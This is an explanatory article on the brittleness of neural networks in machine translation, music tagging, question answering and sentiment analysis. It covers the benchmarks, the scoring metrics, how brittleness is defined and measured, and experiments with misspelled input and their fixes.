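# Brittleness of deep learning in machine translation, music tagging, question answering and sentiment analysis

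## The four tasks and how their systems are trained and scored

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. During the 2010s it became the usual way to build systems that translate text, describe recorded music, answer questions about a passage, or judge whether writing is favourable. These systems often score close to people on standard tests, but researchers have repeatedly found that changes people would consider unimportant can make them fail. This tendency is called brittleness.

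Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave a translation network a German sentence with scrambled letters. A German speaker translated it without trouble, but the network produced a loop of words about "the most important features" of Cambridge. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, found that tempo changes of at most 6 per cent reduced a network to the level of random guessing, although it had correctly named the dance style of 190 out of 206 ballroom recordings. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added an irrelevant sentence about "Jeff Dean" to a paragraph on American football, and a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase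 Networks*, reordered the sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" without changing its meaning, and a sentiment classifier that had got the original right got the new version wrong.

### Training and held-out testing

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, such as a German sentence with its English translation or a film review with the label "positive". The network computes an answer, and a formula called the cost function measures how far that answer is from the right one. The training program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the cost, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and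 Music Adversaries*, describe this procedure, gradient descent, as the usual one for deep networks. The program repeats it over the whole collection many times.

The training procedure includes no explicit rules of grammar or harmony. Belinkov and Glass (2019) note in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that language networks typically learn from pairs of input and output alone, with no explicit linguistic features. A network can learn any regularity in the examples that lowers the training loss, whether or not its designers intended it.

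Before training starts, researchers put part of the collection aside. They use a validation set (also known as a development set) to choose between versions of the network, and a test set, which played no part in training, for the score they publish. That score is an average. If the test set has N examples and the system earns credit v on each, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a perfect one, then

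score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

The held-out test guards well against memorising, since a network that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. But the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions, so the score only estimates performance on inputs of that kind. Belinkov and Glass point out that most language benchmarks are drawn from ordinary text and so reflect how often each phenomenon occurs there, which makes them suited to measuring average performance. If one test sentence in a hundred contains a misspelling, a system that fails on every such sentence loses only one point, which is easy to miss in the total score.

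Another difficulty, which Jia and Liang stress, is that a system can pass by relying on patterns that happen to give the right answer on most test examples. If film reviews that mention a certain actor are mostly favourable in the training data, they will be mostly favourable in the test data too, because both sets come from the same collection. A system that relies on the actor's name then gets the same credit for a correct answer as one that reads the review.

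### Translation

A translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. It is trained on parallel texts, which pair each sentence with a human translation. Belinkov and Bisk used TED talks and their English versions. The collection has 235,000 training sentences for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech, with test sets of roughly 800 to 1,400 sentences. A newer test set, FLORES-200, contains the same sentences in about 200 languages, which makes it easy to test one system on many language pairs. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) uses it to test translation to and from English for German, French, Korean and Portuguese.

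Translations are hard to score because a sentence can have many good ones. The older measure, BLEU, compares the output with a human reference translation. It calculates the proportion of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then combines the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, but good systems score far below 100 because a sound translation that uses different words from the reference gets little credit. On clean TED talks, the networks that Belinkov and Bisk tested scored between 25.7 (for one of the Czech systems) and 42.5 (for French). BLEU scores from different test sets are not comparable.

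COMET, the newer measure, is itself a neural network, trained on human judgements of translation quality. It computes a score from the source sentence, the system's output and a reference translation. COMET scores fall in a narrow range, so a difference of four points can separate very different systems. For clean English-to-German text, Peters and Martins report 84.6 for a small network with 74 million weights and 88.5 for GPT-3.5, a large model from OpenAI. When they tested translation of misspelled text, they still gave COMET the clean source sentence, because otherwise a low score might have reflected COMET's errors on the misspellings as much as the translation system's.

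Most of these networks process text as subword pieces, which are character strings from a fixed vocabulary learned from text. The smaller models that Peters and Martins tried have vocabularies of about 30,000 to 60,000 pieces. A common word is a single piece, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. With one model's vocabulary, clean English text averaged 1.25 pieces per word, and text with keyboard typos averaged 2.71. Networks that process single characters avoid this splitting, but their inputs are longer and they run more slowly.

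### Music tagging and genre recognition

Most music systems first convert a recording into a spectrogram. A program cuts the sound into short overlapping windows (46 milliseconds each in Kereliuk and colleagues' work), computes how much energy each window has at each frequency, and places the results side by side to form an image with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. The mel spectrogram, common in tagging, groups the frequencies into 96 or 128 bands, spaced roughly according to how people perceive pitch.

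Genre recognition systems assign exactly one label to each track. The most popular public dataset for the task, GTZAN, comes from work by George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook in 2002. It contains 1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds each, 100 for each of ten genres, including blues and rock. Systems are scored on accuracy, the share of excerpts they label correctly, and random guessing would score 10 per cent. According to *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012), reported accuracy rose from 61 per cent in the original work to 83 per cent. A higher reported figure of 91 per cent turned out to have resulted from a bug.

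It is unclear what a high score on GTZAN measures. *Machine learning for music genre* (2019) cites a study in which musical experts agreed with the dataset's labels only 59.1 per cent of the time on average. A system that scores 83 per cent matches the labels far more often than the experts did, and musical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The contents of the dataset may explain some of it. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) found 50 exact repetitions among the excerpts and traced all 100 blues excerpts to nine artists.

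Kereliuk and colleagues measured how this affects a held-out test. They first divided GTZAN at random into 500 excerpts for training, 250 for validation and 250 for testing. They then removed 70 duplicated or distorted files and divided the remaining 930 so that no artist appeared in more than one part. With the second division, the share of excerpts labelled correctly was more than 30 percentage points lower in most genres. Both divisions hold out excerpts for testing, but with the random one a system can label some of them correctly by recognising a voice or a recording from the training set.

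Music tagging, which has partly replaced genre recognition, allows many labels per track. The system decides separately whether each tag on a fixed list applies, so a clip can be both "guitar" and "female vocal". Tags often come from the listening site last.fm, where people mostly write genres, but Sturm also found instruments, moods, uses such as "exercise", and "favorite song of all time". The standard dataset MagnaTagATune has 25,877 clips of about 30 seconds with tags for genre, mood and instrumentation. Researchers conventionally keep the 50 most frequent tags, train on the first 12 of the dataset's 16 folders, validate on the thirteenth and test on the last three (Won, Ferraro and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of CNN-based Automatic Music Tagging Models*).

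Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Most tags are absent from most clips, so a system that answered "no" every time would usually be right. Researchers instead look at the numerical score the system gives each clip for a tag, and report two areas under curves, averaged over the tags:

- ROC-AUC is the chance that a random clip with the tag gets a higher score than a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
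- PR-AUC summarises precision (the share of the clips marked with a tag that really have it) against recall (the share of the clips with the tag that the system finds). Guessing gives a value close to the tag's frequency, which for a rare tag is near zero.

The best model in the comparison by Won and colleagues scored 0.913 on ROC-AUC and 0.461 on PR-AUC for the same predictions. When a tag is rare, even a low false-positive rate among the many clips without it can produce more false positives than correct detections, which sharply lowers PR-AUC but not ROC-AUC.

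Much of the early evidence of brittleness in music concerns genre recognition, and it applies only partly to tagging. A genre recogniser that changes its answer from "country" to "disco" has clearly made an error, but if a tagger's scores all shift by a similar amount, the clips may stay in nearly the same order and the area under the curve will hardly change.

### Question answering

In the form of question answering most relevant here, a system receives a paragraph and a question and answers with a stretch of words copied from the paragraph. The main dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write up to five questions on each of 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the answers, which yielded 107,785 question-answer pairs. They split the data at random by article, with 80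 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for development and testing. Because every question has its answer in the paragraph, a system never has to decide whether an answer is there, and can do well by picking the stretch of text that looks most like one.

Exact match, the stricter of SQuAD's two scores, is the share of answers identical to one that a person gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, leaving out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system's answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the system's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference, so precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Both words of the reference are in the system's answer, so recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

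F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

The same answer gets an exact match score of 0. "Jeff Dean" in place of "John Elway" scores 0 on both exact match and F1. If a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest score against any of them, and the published figure is the average over all questions.

People scored 77.0 per cent on exact match and 86.8 on F1 in the first release, and Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to disagreements over how much of a phrase to include. Their baseline, a simple statistical model, got an F1 of 51.0. Within about a year the best system reached an F1 of 84.7, compared with a newer human figure of 91.2. Jia and Liang began adding sentences to the paragraphs at this point.

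### Sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis has the simplest output of the four tasks. The system takes a sentence or a longer text and gives it a label, in most studies "positive" or "negative". Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. It contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. People also labeled 215,154 phrases within them, so that a system can learn how "not" or "but" alters the words around it. Researchers use a version with two labels (SST-2) and one with five grades (SST-5).

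Sentiment analysis is scored by accuracy, and random guessing on a balanced two-way test would get about 50 per cent. Socher and colleagues raised the best result on single sentences from 80 to 85.4 per cent. The classifier that Iyyer and colleagues later tested with reworded sentences scored 83.1 per cent, which was typical of its generation. Because there are only two labels, if a classifier labels a sentence correctly and then changes the label after a rewording that keeps the meaning, the new label is wrong.

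### From one network per task to large language models

Each system in the early studies was trained for one task on that task's dataset, and a translation system usually covered a single pair of languages. Many of the language systems were recurrent networks, which process a text in order and keep a running summary of it. The most common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Iyyer and colleagues used for their sentiment classifier. Most music taggers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an input, because a spectrogram can be processed much like a photograph.

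Peters and Martins describe how translation systems then moved to the transformer, a 2017 design that replaced the running summary with attention, a mechanism that lets every piece of a text draw directly on every other piece. Developers then trained single transformers on many languages together, partly to help languages with little parallel text. One such model, NLLB, covers 202 languages, and the version Peters and Martins tested has 3.3 billion weights. Developers train large language models first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then on examples of instructions followed by good responses. To get a translation, a user writes a request and pastes in the sentence. The same model can also answer a question about a paragraph or label a review, and some models now accept recordings as well as text.

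This has made results on held-out tests harder to interpret. With SQuAD or the TED talks, anyone could check what the training data contained and how the test examples related to it. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, and Peters and Martins warn that this makes it difficult to draw scientific conclusions about GPT-3.5. The training text may include a public test set, as well as many misspelled or reworded sentences. When a large model handles an altered input well, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was trained on similar inputs.

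## What brittleness means and how it is measured

A charge of brittleness has four parts: a system, an input that it handles correctly, a change to that input that leaves the right answer as it was, and a wrong output on the changed input. Write f for the system, x for the input, a for the right answer and T for the change. The system breaks on x under T when

f(x) = a, a is still the right answer to T(x), and f(T(x)) ≠ a.

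Brittleness is the tendency to break in this way, so it is measured as a rate over many inputs and a stated set of changes. A single broken example shows only that the rate is above zero. The changes must be stated because a system may be brittle to misspellings but not to rewording. In translation, where a sentence can have many correct translations and quality is a matter of degree, a system breaks when it translates the altered sentence clearly worse than the original.

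Jia and Liang require an altered example to be valid, meaning that a person would judge the stated answer correct for the altered question and paragraph. They also require it to be "close" to the original. They leave closeness vague, which does little harm, but validity has to be strict because otherwise an output counted as wrong may be right.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests current language models on questions from existing benchmarks and on altered versions of the same questions. A change counts as valid if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 samples for each pairing of a benchmark with a type of change. For the riskiest types (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words), three experts also labelled 35 samples per pairing. Overall, 99.8 per cent of the judged cases kept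 all the crucial information. This is good evidence that the information was still there, but it doesn't show that a person could use it as easily as before.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang illustrate two opposite faults that can make a system fail, oversensitivity and overstability. An image classifier is oversensitive if adding invisible noise to a photograph changes the label it assigns, because the meaning of the input has not changed. The sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but report different events, and a system that treats them as the same is overstable.

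Overstability can lead to brittleness. Suppose a paragraph says that Tesla left for Prague in 1880, and the question is which city he moved to that year. Adding the sentence about Tadakatsu changes what the paragraph means, but the answer is still Prague. An overstable system takes the new sentence for a statement about Tesla and answers "Chicago". Its output changes when it should not, because the system ignored the different name and date. Correcting one fault could therefore worsen the other, since a system trained to ignore small differences may also ignore the ones that matter.

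### Low accuracy, new subject matter and adversarial examples

Brittleness is different from low accuracy. A system that correctly answers the same 60 questions out of 100 however they are worded is weak but not brittle. If a system answers 95 correctly but misses a different five each time the questions are reworded, it is somewhat brittle despite its high score. Brittleness matters when people choose between systems because it can change how they rank. Romanou and colleagues ranked six openly available models on each benchmark, and applying a single type of change altered the ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

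A change of subject matter is a different problem. If a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews does badly on reviews of vacuum cleaners, it is failing on new inputs, not altered versions of ones it classified correctly. What counts as a correct answer may also have changed. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, point out that genre recognisers lose accuracy on collections other than those they were trained on, and that annotators of different collections use labels such as "rock" differently. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement between annotators. Testing a system on two versions of the same recording avoids this problem.

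Adversarial examples are one means of finding brittleness. Belinkov and Glass describe the usual search as a problem of minimisation: given an input x with label l, find the x′ that

minimises ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′ and l ≠ l′,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The right answer appears nowhere in this formula. For images the small distance stands in for it, since a change that nobody can see cannot have turned a cat into a dog. Text has no such safeguard. Letters and words are discrete, no distance between sentences is obviously the correct one, and an edit of one word can reverse the meaning. Searches over text therefore need a separate check of validity.

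Some studies check only whether people can classify the altered text correctly, and Belinkov and Glass object that this does not show how noticeable the change was. For measuring brittleness, though, correct classification is the right check, because even an obvious change can leave the correct answer the same.

Writers also define "adversarial example" differently. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, note that some reserve the term for inputs that closely resemble an original, while the more popular definition covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The broader definition includes patterns of static that an image classifier labels "dog". These mistakes don't count as brittleness, because static has no correct label to preserve.

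### Natural, random and searched changes

Natural changes are ones people made, such as real misspellings or another person's wording of the same question. If researchers collect them where the system will be used, the failure rate estimates how often its users will encounter failures. However, misspellings by language learners may not be representative of those by hurried native speakers. Natural errors also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure.

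To make random changes, a program applies a rule, such as swapping two letters in every tenth word, without using any information from the system being tested. The program can vary one property at a time, which helps trace the cause of a failure. The test measures the average failure rate under that rule, which applies to ordinary use only to the extent that the rule resembles the errors people make.

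To find a searched change, a program tries many alterations on the system and keeps the most harmful one. If the search makes the system fail, it proves that a weakness exists, but the failure rate it produces is not the rate that ordinary users would see. An unsuccessful search proves little, because a better one might have succeeded.

Searching for the worst case also picks up errors unrelated to the alteration. When Jia and Liang tested human readers, they scored an F1 of 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 when each paragraph had one randomly chosen distractor sentence added. The score fell to 79.5 when each question was given its worst score over up to five distractors. A separate group of three workers saw each distractor, so using more distractors gave more chances for an unrelated error. If each group erred independently on 5 per cent of questions, the chance that at least one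 of five groups would err on a given question would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Where people went from a right answer to a wrong one, only 27.3 per cent of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a test that searches for altered questions a model gets wrong may find some errors that arose by chance. Such a test needs a control that runs the unaltered question the same number of times.

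Belinkov and Glass say that whether a system should be expected to handle specially chosen cases depends on one's goals. The makers of a spam filter have to assume that somebody is searching for its weaknesses. For someone translating a hotel booking, average performance on natural errors is a more useful measure.

### Measures

The most common measure is the drop in average score from the original inputs to the altered ones. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues report that word-level changes such as typos lowered the scores of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so the measure includes a limited search for the worst case.

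Jia and Liang's adversarial accuracy applies the ordinary average to altered examples. If A is the adversary, meaning the procedure that alters an example (with or without consulting the system f), and v is the credit for each answer, then over N examples

Adv(f) = [v(A(x₁, a₁, f), f) + … + v(A(x_N, a_N, f), f)] / N.

If A always found the most harmful change in a permitted set, Adv(f) would be the worst-case credit for f over that set. Practical searches miss some harmful changes, so the measured value is an upper limit on the worst-case credit.

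Both of these are averages, which can stay level while individual answers change. The share of items broken avoids this by measuring the fraction of initially correct answers that become wrong. Consistency is the share of all items that the system gets right in every version tried.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 90 right in each. If it gets the same ten questions wrong both times, it is right in both wordings on 90. If the two sets of ten failures don't overlap, it is right in both on only 80. Independent failures would give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. In general, if the shares right in the two wordings are p and q, consistency (the share right in both) lies between p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the smaller of p and q.

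| Measure | Same ten questions fail | Different ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in average score | 0 points | 0 points |
| Share of items broken by the second wording | 0 of 90 (0%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Consistency | 90% | 80% |
| Share of variance due to wording | 0% | 56% |

The last row is the brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

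Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance between questions in how often the system gets them right, and reflects their difficulty for that system. V_prompt is the variance between wordings of the same question, averaged over questions. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y), where Var(Y) is the total variance. In the right-hand column, 20 questions have one right and one wrong answer, so each has a variance of 0.25 and V_prompt is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56 per cent.

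By this measure, changes of form accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than about a quarter in the commercial ones. The score reflects how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording, so even a nearly perfect system can have a high one. A system with 99 right answers in each wording, and a different failure in each, would score 51 per cent. The system in the table scores almost the same, although the second wording breaks ten of its answers rather than one. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so V_prompt also includes any randomness in the model's answers, and they treat it as an upper bound.

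When researchers can vary the amount of noise, n, they can fit a line to the scores, S(n) ≈ S(0) − bn, where the slope b is the score lost per unit of noise. If the decline is roughly straight, they can use b to compare systems that start from different scores. On two large open models, Romanou and colleagues found a mostly steady decline as typos accumulated, which a single slope would describe reasonably well. Extra quotation marks around the prompt caused sharper drops at higher amounts, so one slope would fit them poorly. Extra spaces and blank lines often made little difference.

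Consistency falls as the number of versions grows. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all of four attempts right 89 per cent of the time, but all of 16 only 61 per cent of the time. Figures are therefore comparable only if the number of attempts is the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent results of this kind. It tested 18 models on simple tasks in families of four prompts. The best five models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed across repeated runs and related prompts. The prompts in each family are closely related tasks, not just rewordings, and the researchers kept only starting prompts that some model had already failed at least once. The result therefore concerns reliability in a wider sense than brittleness.

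### Changes that are superficial for one task and not for another

If a program speeds up a recording tagged "slow" and "guitar", a tagger may well be right to drop "slow", but it should still apply "guitar". Sturm and Flexer's experiment raises a subtler version of this problem. They trained simple classifiers on ballroom recordings labelled by dance style, then made the test recordings up to 10 per cent faster or slower without changing the pitch. Accuracy clearly depended on the tempo. The alteration is a valid test of rhythm recognition because it leaves the rhythm unchanged. But competition rules set the tempo of a Viennese waltz at 174 to 180 beats per minute, and stretching such a recording to 1.1 times its length would slow it to 164 at most. If the label means "music for a competition Viennese waltz", the classifier would be correct to drop it.

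Adding "not" to a review is a tiny edit, but it usually reverses the correct label. A classifier that still outputs "positive" when "the acting is good" becomes "the acting is not good" is overstable, but it has not broken in the sense defined above, because the correct label changed. Adding "not" does not always reverse the label, since "I could not recommend this film more highly" is praise. A list of safe and unsafe edits cannot settle such cases, so someone has to judge the altered sentences.

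It is less clear whether difficulty with scrambled words counts as brittleness, because people find them harder to read too. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) had 30 students read 80 sentences in which about 40 per cent of the words had transposed letters. Reading speed fell from 255 words a minute to 227 when the transposed letters were inside words, 189 when they were at the ends and 163 when they were at the beginnings. The students still answered comprehension questions accurately, though half reported not understanding a few words. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, which describes a later experiment with younger and older adults, reports average comprehension of 96 per cent, with no reliable difference between normal and transposed text. In earlier work that Rayner and colleagues cite, replacing letters did more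 damage than transposing them. It at least doubled reading time and reduced comprehension in most conditions.

According to a well-known internet text, readers can cope with any order of letters as long as the first and last stay in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'* explains why the text seems to support its own claim. Many of its words are too short to scramble, and most of the swaps are between neighbouring letters and preserve the sound of the word. "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery" follows the same rule but is much harder to read. If every letter can move, only context can distinguish "salt", "slat" and "last", and a sentence may no longer have one right translation. Light scrambling is therefore a valid test of a translation system, but complete scrambling is valid only if a check shows that readers can still recover the sentence.

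A change is therefore superficial only relative to a task, which must include a rule for what counts as the right answer. Swapping two letters is a superficial change in translation, but a spelling checker should react to it. This definition is harder to apply when people disagree about the right answer. Sturm and Flexer cite a study in which human accuracy at sorting songs into 19 genres ranged from 26 to 71 per cent. If listeners disagree about a track's genre and a recogniser changes its label from "rock" to "pop" after light filtering, the recogniser is unstable, but it is hard to say that its second answer is wrong.

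### People as the standard of comparison

Many reports of brittleness also make the stronger claim that people are robust where machines are not. One objection is that researchers have measured human perception badly. In an earlier study, researchers distorted voice commands so that speech-recognition software understood them but people reportedly heard noise, and no listener could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and set easier tasks in five experiments with 100 recruits each. Listeners could tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase and solve simple sums. People can thus understand more of such speech than a transcription test shows. Zhou and Firestone (2019) similarly found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often pick the label a network would give to an apparently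 meaningless image.

A related complaint is that people and machines are given different tests. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recalls Firestone's distinction between performance, which a test records, and competence, which the test conditions may conceal in both people and machines. People, unlike software, get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. People are also not always consistent. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), they gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so every time. Those questions had no right answer, however, and consistency does not imply correctness, since a system that always answers "B" is perfectly consistent.

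People and networks agree less about adversarial images than the first results suggested. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from a prominent paper and ran five new experiments. Agreement was much weaker than reported, varied with the choice of images and the design of the experiment, and vanished for images made by some well-known methods. Barely visible alterations do influence people, but only slightly. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people chose the answer favoured by the alteration on 52 per cent of trials, while a network did so on 85.3 per cent.

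More basically, brittleness as defined here does not require people and machines to perceive alike. People are needed to establish the right answer, and they can take as long as they like. If they agree that a misspelled sentence still has the same translation, a system that mistranslates it has failed at translation, even if the misspelling slowed the readers down.

The objection has more force against the claim that a system is less robust than people. Supporting that claim requires human scores on the same altered items, under conditions that let both people and the system show what they can do. Jia and Liang's test with one random distractor, in which people lost 3.4 points of F1, comes close to meeting this requirement. Reading experiments make the comparison harder, because people with unlimited time can compensate for a difficult text by reading more slowly. A translation network that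 uses a fixed amount of computation on each piece of text cannot slow down, so its difficulty shows up as errors.

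## Translation of misspelled and slightly altered sentences

The scrambled German sentence about Cambridge is part of a larger test, in which Belinkov and Bisk misspelled words in the source text of the TED talks and measured how far BLEU fell. They compared three networks that translate into English but process words differently. Nematus uses subword pieces, and char2char processes a sentence as one long string of characters. The third, charCNN, keeps words as units and computes a representation of each word from its letters, with filters that span six characters. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on the talks and used ready-made German and Czech versions of the other two.

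### Misspellings by rule and by people

Four of the five kinds of noise were synthetic. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more, so that "noise" becomes "nosie". A middle scramble shuffles all the letters except the first and last, and a full scramble shuffles every letter. A keyboard error replaces one letter in each word with the letter on a neighbouring key, so that "noise" becomes "noide".

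The fifth kind of alteration used misspellings that people had made. Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so they built a table of misspellings from corrections to French and German Wikipedia articles and from essays by learners of German and Czech. They replaced every word in the talks that had an entry in the table with one of its misspellings. This altered 41 per cent of the words in the French test set, 40 per cent in the German and 51 per cent in the Czech.

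| Source language and network | Clean | Swap | Keyboard | Full scramble | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 10.2 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 11.4 |
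| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 11.9 |

Every noisy score is less than half the clean one. Nematus did worst on swaps and keyboard errors in both its languages, but the character-based networks did only a little better. In French and Czech, middle scrambles lowered scores about as much as single swaps. The full scramble is weaker evidence of brittleness than the swaps, because a human reader might not recover the sentence either. Natural errors look milder than keyboard errors partly because they left about half or more of the words unchanged, while keyboard errors changed every word.

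Ordinary text rarely contains this many mistakes. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) varied the density of natural errors in the same talks, using a transformer that reads words through character filters. The model's BLEU score for German was 34.2 on clean text, 32.7 with 2.4 per cent of the words misspelled, 27.9 with 9.7 per cent and 12.5 with 39 per cent. It lost about 0.6 points for each per cent of words misspelled, so it would lose a little over one point on German text with one misspelled word in fifty.

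The comparison with people is based on one person translating one sentence. The German speaker who translated the Cambridge text had never seen it before and found it easy. Nematus copied most of the misspelled German words into its output, and charCNN produced a sentence about crude oil, recycling and a "cool cap". The person's translation shows that the sentence's meaning could be recovered, but it does not measure how well a person would translate whole talks with two in five words misspelled.

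A spell-checker recovered only some of the lost translation quality in French and German, and none in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk ran the talks through Google Translate with natural errors, and again after Google's spell-checker had corrected the text. They accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it flagged. The errors lowered the French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it to 21.4. The German score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 and rose to 25.0 after correction. The Czech score fell from 26.5 to 12.3, and correction lowered it further, to 11.2. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the checker often offered a long list of candidates. A checker that chose among them by context might have done better.

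### What a misspelling does to subword pieces

The usual way to make subword pieces, byte-pair encoding, starts from single letters. A program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the training text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It keeps the joins in a numbered list and splits any new word by applying the list in order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the list held only five joins:

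1. n + o → no
2. i + s → is
3. is + e → ise
4. no + ise → noise
5. i + e → ie

For the word "noise", the first join gives no-i-s-e, the second no-is-e, the third no-ise, and the fourth the whole word. For "nosie", the first join gives no-s-i-e. The next three don't apply because "s" now comes before "i", and the fifth gives no-s-ie, so swapping two letters leaves three pieces instead of one.

The network receives each piece as a number rather than as letters, and uses the number to look up a vector, a list of several hundred values adjusted during training. The vector for "noise" reflects every training sentence in which the word occurred, while the vectors for "no", "s" and "ie" reflect the other words that contain those pieces. The lookup table does not record that "no", "s" and "ie" in a row have the same letters as "noise". Unless the training text contained that misspelling or similar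 ones, the later layers must rely on the surrounding words, which provide little information if they are misspelled too.

Character-based networks don't look up whole pieces, but they have a related weakness. Karpukhin and colleagues explain that the filters in these networks learn to respond to particular strings of letters. "Noise" contains the three-letter strings "noi", "ois" and "ise", while "nosie" contains "nos", "osi" and "sie". The two words have the same letters but share none of these strings, so the network may compute very different representations for them.

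### Networks that ignore letter order

If the trouble lies in the order of letters, a designer can remove order from the representation. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with a network called meanChar, which gives every letter c a vector e(c) and represents a word of n letters by the average:

v(word) = [e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)] / n.

A network that represents each word as the average of its character embeddings gives "noise", "nosie" and "iones" the same representation, so scrambling cannot affect its translations. It scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled French text, while charCNN scored 42.5 on clean text and at most 10.5 on scrambled text. But the network also treats "salt", "slat" and "last" as one word. This overstability makes it robust to scrambling and explains why it did worse on clean text. On Czech it scored only 3.7, possibly because of the language's complex word forms. A keyboard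 error introduces a new letter, which changes the average. On French text with keyboard errors, the network scored 4.3, lower than charCNN.

### Training on misspelled text

The other repair leaves the design alone and changes the training data. Belinkov and Bisk replaced charCNN's training sentences with misspelled versions, keeping the correct translations. These are the French scores:

| Trained on | Clean | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
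|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three, mixed | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

A network trained on one kind of error handled that kind almost as well as clean text, but was generally no better than before on other kinds. The exception was training on fully scrambled words, which also helped with swapped letters and words scrambled only in the middle, both milder forms of scrambling. A network trained on a mix of three kinds of error coped with all three, but its score on clean French fell by 5.5 points. It translated the Cambridge sentence recognisably, though with some odd phrases.

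The weights show how charCNN did this without any change to its design. When it was trained on scrambled words, the weights within each filter became nearly equal, so the filter computed roughly an average and ignored letter order, much as meanChar does. The weights varied widely after training on keyboard or natural errors, and by an intermediate amount after the mixed training.

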